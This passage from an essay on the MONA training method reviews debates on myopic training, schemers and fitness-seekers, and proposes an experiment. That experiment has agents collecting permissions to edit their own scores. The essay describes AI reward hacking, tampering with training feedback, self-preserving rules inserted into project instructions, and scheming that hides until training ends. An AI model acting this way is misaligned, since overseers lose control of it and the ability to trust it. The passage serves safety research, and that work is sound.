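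Ngo's dilemma is most convincing when an overseer forecasts by simulating the agent's later actions in detail, and MONA's rule against outcome-dependent approval is meant to prevent that. Many steps are also useful across a wide range of futures. For example, a building inspector can approve a sound foundation without knowing where the windows will go. But the dilemma remains for work like the rocket, where whether a step is good depends on precise later details.

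Ngo is less worried about agents that tamper directly with their training. He grants that one-step training gives them less reason to look for chances to tamper, but he doubts that an agent would discover tampering by accident. He thinks an agent that tampered would probably have already intended to, so designers should concentrate on preventing that intention. The apple-collecting experiment, which he later co-authored, is a partial counterexample, because its agents came across the blocks that controlled their feedback, although the researchers had put those blocks within easy reach.

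### Replies to Ngo

Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, replied to the essay in its comments. He agreed that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks myopically, and didn't think it was particularly likely to do so in generally intelligent systems. He defended the training on the grounds that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic strategy the best one, whereas a small error in approval rarely will, since the overseer would have to approve of the catastrophic steps. One of his examples was a boat-racing agent that earned points by driving in circles, which a person rating its actions would not have approved of.

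Ngo answered that a useful overseer must approve of actions based on their consequences. If the task is to collect berries and more power would help, the overseer will approve of gaining power. If the overseer can recognize an unacceptable way of gaining power, a reward function could penalize it too. Another commenter thought a dangerous plan would need many nearly independent approvals. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't independent, because the overseer judges each action by whether it serves the same goal.

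The two positions apply to different cases. An overseer would probably reject a berry-collecting robot's proposal to take over a government, but might well approve its requests for a larger budget, a second robot and the keys to the warehouse, each of which is reasonable by itself. Shah's argument covers attempts to gain power that look wrong to the overseer, but it offers less protection when an agent gains power through ordinary, useful steps.

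The MONA paper later adopted Ngo's position on one point. Shah had suggested that an overseer could watch a whole episode before rating its individual actions. Ngo objected that if the agent's early actions led the overseer to overrate the result, the overseer would give all the actions high approval. MONA forbids approval based on outcomes, and the frozen-model loan experiment showed how such approval can bring hacking back.

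Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, was more interested in myopic thinking than in myopic training. He had in mind an agent that tries at each step only to match what its overseer would do. According to *Open Problems with Myopia*, such an agent would never, for example, give someone a simple plan now just to make that person easier to imitate later. Hubinger thought non-myopic training might also produce an agent like this. But MONA scores actions by how helpful they seem, which doesn't require the agent to imitate anyone.

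### Actions that bind a future self

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent might reason during a task about its goals and how it was built, then choose a single action that commits it to those goals in later steps. For example, a coding agent that wanted a certain program to stay in use might add a rule against removing that program to the project's instructions. The overseer approves because clear instructions are useful. In later steps, the agent reads the rule and obeys it because it has learned to follow project instructions. This can happen without any reward for the final outcome, as long as the first step looks as good as the alternatives.

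Farquhar and colleagues stress that RL gives the agent no incentive to pursue long-term goals, but they accept that an agent selected for its other abilities might be inclined to do so anyway. They don't think this is inevitable. They expect RL to give designers finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than is possible with people, though none of their experiments tests this.

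MONA's approval may encourage long-term goals. Joe Carlsmith argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even if the training uses short episodes "aimed at inducing long-term optimization". MONA's approval fits this description because it rewards actions for their distant usefulness. Without the approval, the agent would be under less pressure to think ahead, but it would also lose most of its usefulness on long tasks.

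### Which motives training leaves in place

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) is about which motives could survive training. It starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever computations inside a model produce high-scoring actions. The paper calls such a computation a motivation if the computation favours actions it predicts will bring about a certain result. This definition is a way of predicting behaviour and does not require the model to contain a distinct part that wants things.

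The post describes three kinds of AI that could score about equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want a high score, or something closely tied to being selected, such as remaining in use.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal, and score well so that they will be in a position to pursue it later.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives and habits that together happen to score well.

This reasoning applies to MONA. In the invented example, action A has a lower MONA score than action B but leads to the trick, so its total environment reward is 1.1, compared with 0.8 for B.

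| What the agent wants | First action | Effect of MONA on this motive |
|---|---|---|
| The highest score for its present action | B | Strengthens it |
| The highest total reward from the environment | A | Weakens it |
| Power after training, which it can get only by scoring well now | B | Strengthens it |
| To follow habits that the overseer happens to like | B | Strengthens it |

MONA selects against an agent that gives up some of its present score to get a larger reward later. It doesn't select against a schemer that waits until training is over, because that schemer gives up no score. It also doesn't weaken an agent's desire for total reward when the two actions being compared have the same score. In the loan task, nearly every summary got almost the same approval, so such a desire could easily have survived training.

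When several motives earn the same score, other factors determine which ones the agent ends up with. The post reviews arguments for and against expecting schemers, which score well in order to serve a long-term goal. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting a high score, which makes schemers more likely. But a schemer has to work out that scoring well now serves its real goal, and it may lose this extra reasoning if training never requires it. A model may also keep motives from its earlier training on text. These considerations are too imprecise to yield a probability. For the agents in the MONA experiments, a kludge seems the most likely result, since each agent trained on one narrow task and could score well through habits suited to it.

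The motive matters once circumstances change. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that agents that behave identically in training can act very differently in use. The post also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives change as it reflects on them, which might be the dominant influence.

### Agents that care about one action

The Redwood Research post *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) argues that MONA favours agents that care only about the present action, because it gives each action its own score. When training instead credits one final reward to every action, an agent that wants a high reward for the episode behaves just like one that only wants a high score for its present action. The post adds that MONA doesn't guarantee agents that care only about the present action, and could produce a kludge instead.

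Such an agent might be less likely to seize power, because doing so in a single action would be nearly impossible. But its actions at different steps could still work together. Suppose that at step 1 the agent obtains access to its training records, and at step 50 it uses that access to rewrite its scores. The action at step 1 gets a higher score only if the agent rewrites that score too, and at step 50 it has no selfish reason to. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a thought experiment in which a stranded traveller promises to pay a driver after reaching town. But rewriting one more score would take almost no extra effort, so even a slight concern for earlier steps might be enough to make the agent do it. For this reason, Redwood Research is not very reassured by the obstacles to cooperation between steps.

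Redwood Research also suggests a way to avoid the loss of capability. Once MONA has produced an agent that cares only about its present action, developers could set the approval to almost zero and tell the agent that all its actions now share the final reward. In theory, it would then work as well as an agent that wants reward for the whole episode, but it would again have a reason to carry out multi-step hacks. The change might keep some protection against a takeover while giving up the protection that MONA was designed to provide.

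The agent's motives might not last, either. If an agent mainly wants a high score but also has a slight long-term goal, Redwood Research expects reflection to favor the long-term goal, because an agent that wants reward now has little reason to preserve that desire. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such changes could spread between copies of a model through shared context. This is speculative, but it would be a serious problem for MONA, which shapes an agent only during training.

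### Byrnes and human pride

Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because it makes AI less capable, but he still thinks approval-directed agents are promising. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tries to separate the idea from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the methods that Christiano hoped would produce such agents. In IDA, a person works with copies of an AI to solve harder problems, and training produces a faster AI that does the same work. Byrnes doesn't believe IDA could lead to very powerful AI, so he looks to people for a working example of approval-directed agents.

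He begins with a distinction from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to get a high future rating from a person may brainwash that person. If the agent judges its plans by what the person thinks now, a plan to brainwash them gets a low rating, because the person hasn't been brainwashed yet.

Byrnes thinks pride can deter people from winning approval by deceit. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex might be able to trick Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, and so win his approval. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and it becomes unappealing. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when their self-image matches what someone they admire would want them to be. He adds that some people live up to such a self-image even when they are confident nobody would ever find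 out if they didn't.

In MONA, an overseer outside the agent gives each action an approval score after the agent has chosen it, and that score doesn't show whether the agent was trying to be honest or to look honest.

Byrnes also explains why a human overseer could not judge every plan an agent considers. A person considers several plans per second, or millions per year, and people may be unable to read an AI's plans at all. The agent would therefore need a learned substitute for the overseer, but the substitute might come to differ from the real overseer, and it might be unable to interpret plans that go beyond the overseer's knowledge. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to solve either problem and has no plan for building such an agent. In the comments, a reader added that if imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, nothing corrects it. MONA has an advantage here because its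 overseer remains separate from the agent and can revise its judgements.

### How much of Christiano's proposal the experiments tested

Christiano proposed agents that act on their overseer's judgement. The MONA experiments tested a training signal meant to encourage this, but they provide much less evidence about how the resulting agents made their choices.

The language-model tasks had only two steps, so an agent had one chance to prepare for a later action and no chance to show that it was pursuing a goal that took ten steps to reach. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a single score at each step that combined immediate reward with approval. The model that rated the tests did not have to predict anything, because the designers had already decided that valid, correct tests would be useful later. Most of the overseer's foresight, which is central to Christiano's proposal, therefore came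 from the instructions.

The experiments measured the agents' behavior, which could have come from several motives. For example, changing the nationality on a loan application shows whether the decision depends on nationality, but an agent could decide fairly out of respect for the overseer's wishes, a desire for a high score or habit. The agents' text offered few clues to their motives. In the programming task, they wrote only tests and code. The loan agents summarized the factors they considered relevant, but under ordinary RL those summaries hid the real basis for the decision.

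In Camera Dropbox, the episodes were long enough for extended plans, but the agents were tables of values or small neural networks that could not reason about who was rating them or what would happen after training. So the agent that unlearned its hack could not have been planning to behave well only until training ended.

### An experiment on motives

A more direct test would use a capable language model and tasks of perhaps 50 steps, with an overseer that has to predict how useful each action will be. Researchers would train one copy with MONA and another with ordinary RL on the same feedback, and keep a third untrained for comparison. They would then stop training and give all three an unfamiliar task in which an agent could gain something over many steps by acting against the overseer's stated wishes.

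For instance, an agent managing a company's files could collect five separate permissions that together let it edit its own score. The instructions would forbid the edit. Each permission would be allowed but slightly inconvenient to obtain, so that an agent with no interest in the edit would have no reason to collect them all. Some trials would begin with no permissions, and others with all five already in place. Different motives predict different results:

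| What the agent wants | Starts with no permissions | Starts with all five |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for its present action | Works honestly | Edits the score |
| A high score for the whole episode | Collects permissions, then edits | Edits the score |
| To remain in use, and it expects to be caught | Works honestly | Works honestly |
| To do what the overseer wants | Works honestly | Works honestly |

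If the copy trained with MONA edited its score only when it already had the permissions, that would be good evidence that it optimized single actions. If it collected the permissions itself, MONA would have failed to prevent long-range planning against the overseer's wishes. Comparing it with the untrained copy would show whether the planning was present before training.

The last two rows of the table look the same, so the test would need another condition to separate them. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its training in an isolated system and see what it does. An agent that wants reward should accept the offer, while an agent that wants to remain in use would probably refuse to avoid detection. Researchers could therefore add trials in which the agent has good reason to believe that nobody will notice the edit. A capable model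 would be difficult to convince and might suspect a test anyway.

The researchers should also check that their test can detect a long-term goal. Before MONA training, they could give some copies of the agent a long-term goal, such as getting a particular company's software adopted, and confirm that those copies pursue it over many steps. If the copies still pursued it after MONA training, the method would have left the goal in place. If they stopped, the researchers could let them work for longer with a memory that carried over between tasks, then repeat the test to see whether the goal returned.

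Clear evidence that an agent was pursuing a long-term goal would be more informative than a test in which it made no attempt to do so. If an agent made no attempt in 300 independent trials, researchers could be 95% confident that it would make one in fewer than about 1% of such trials. That limit would apply only to situations like the test, and an agent with a long-term goal might be waiting for a better opportunity.
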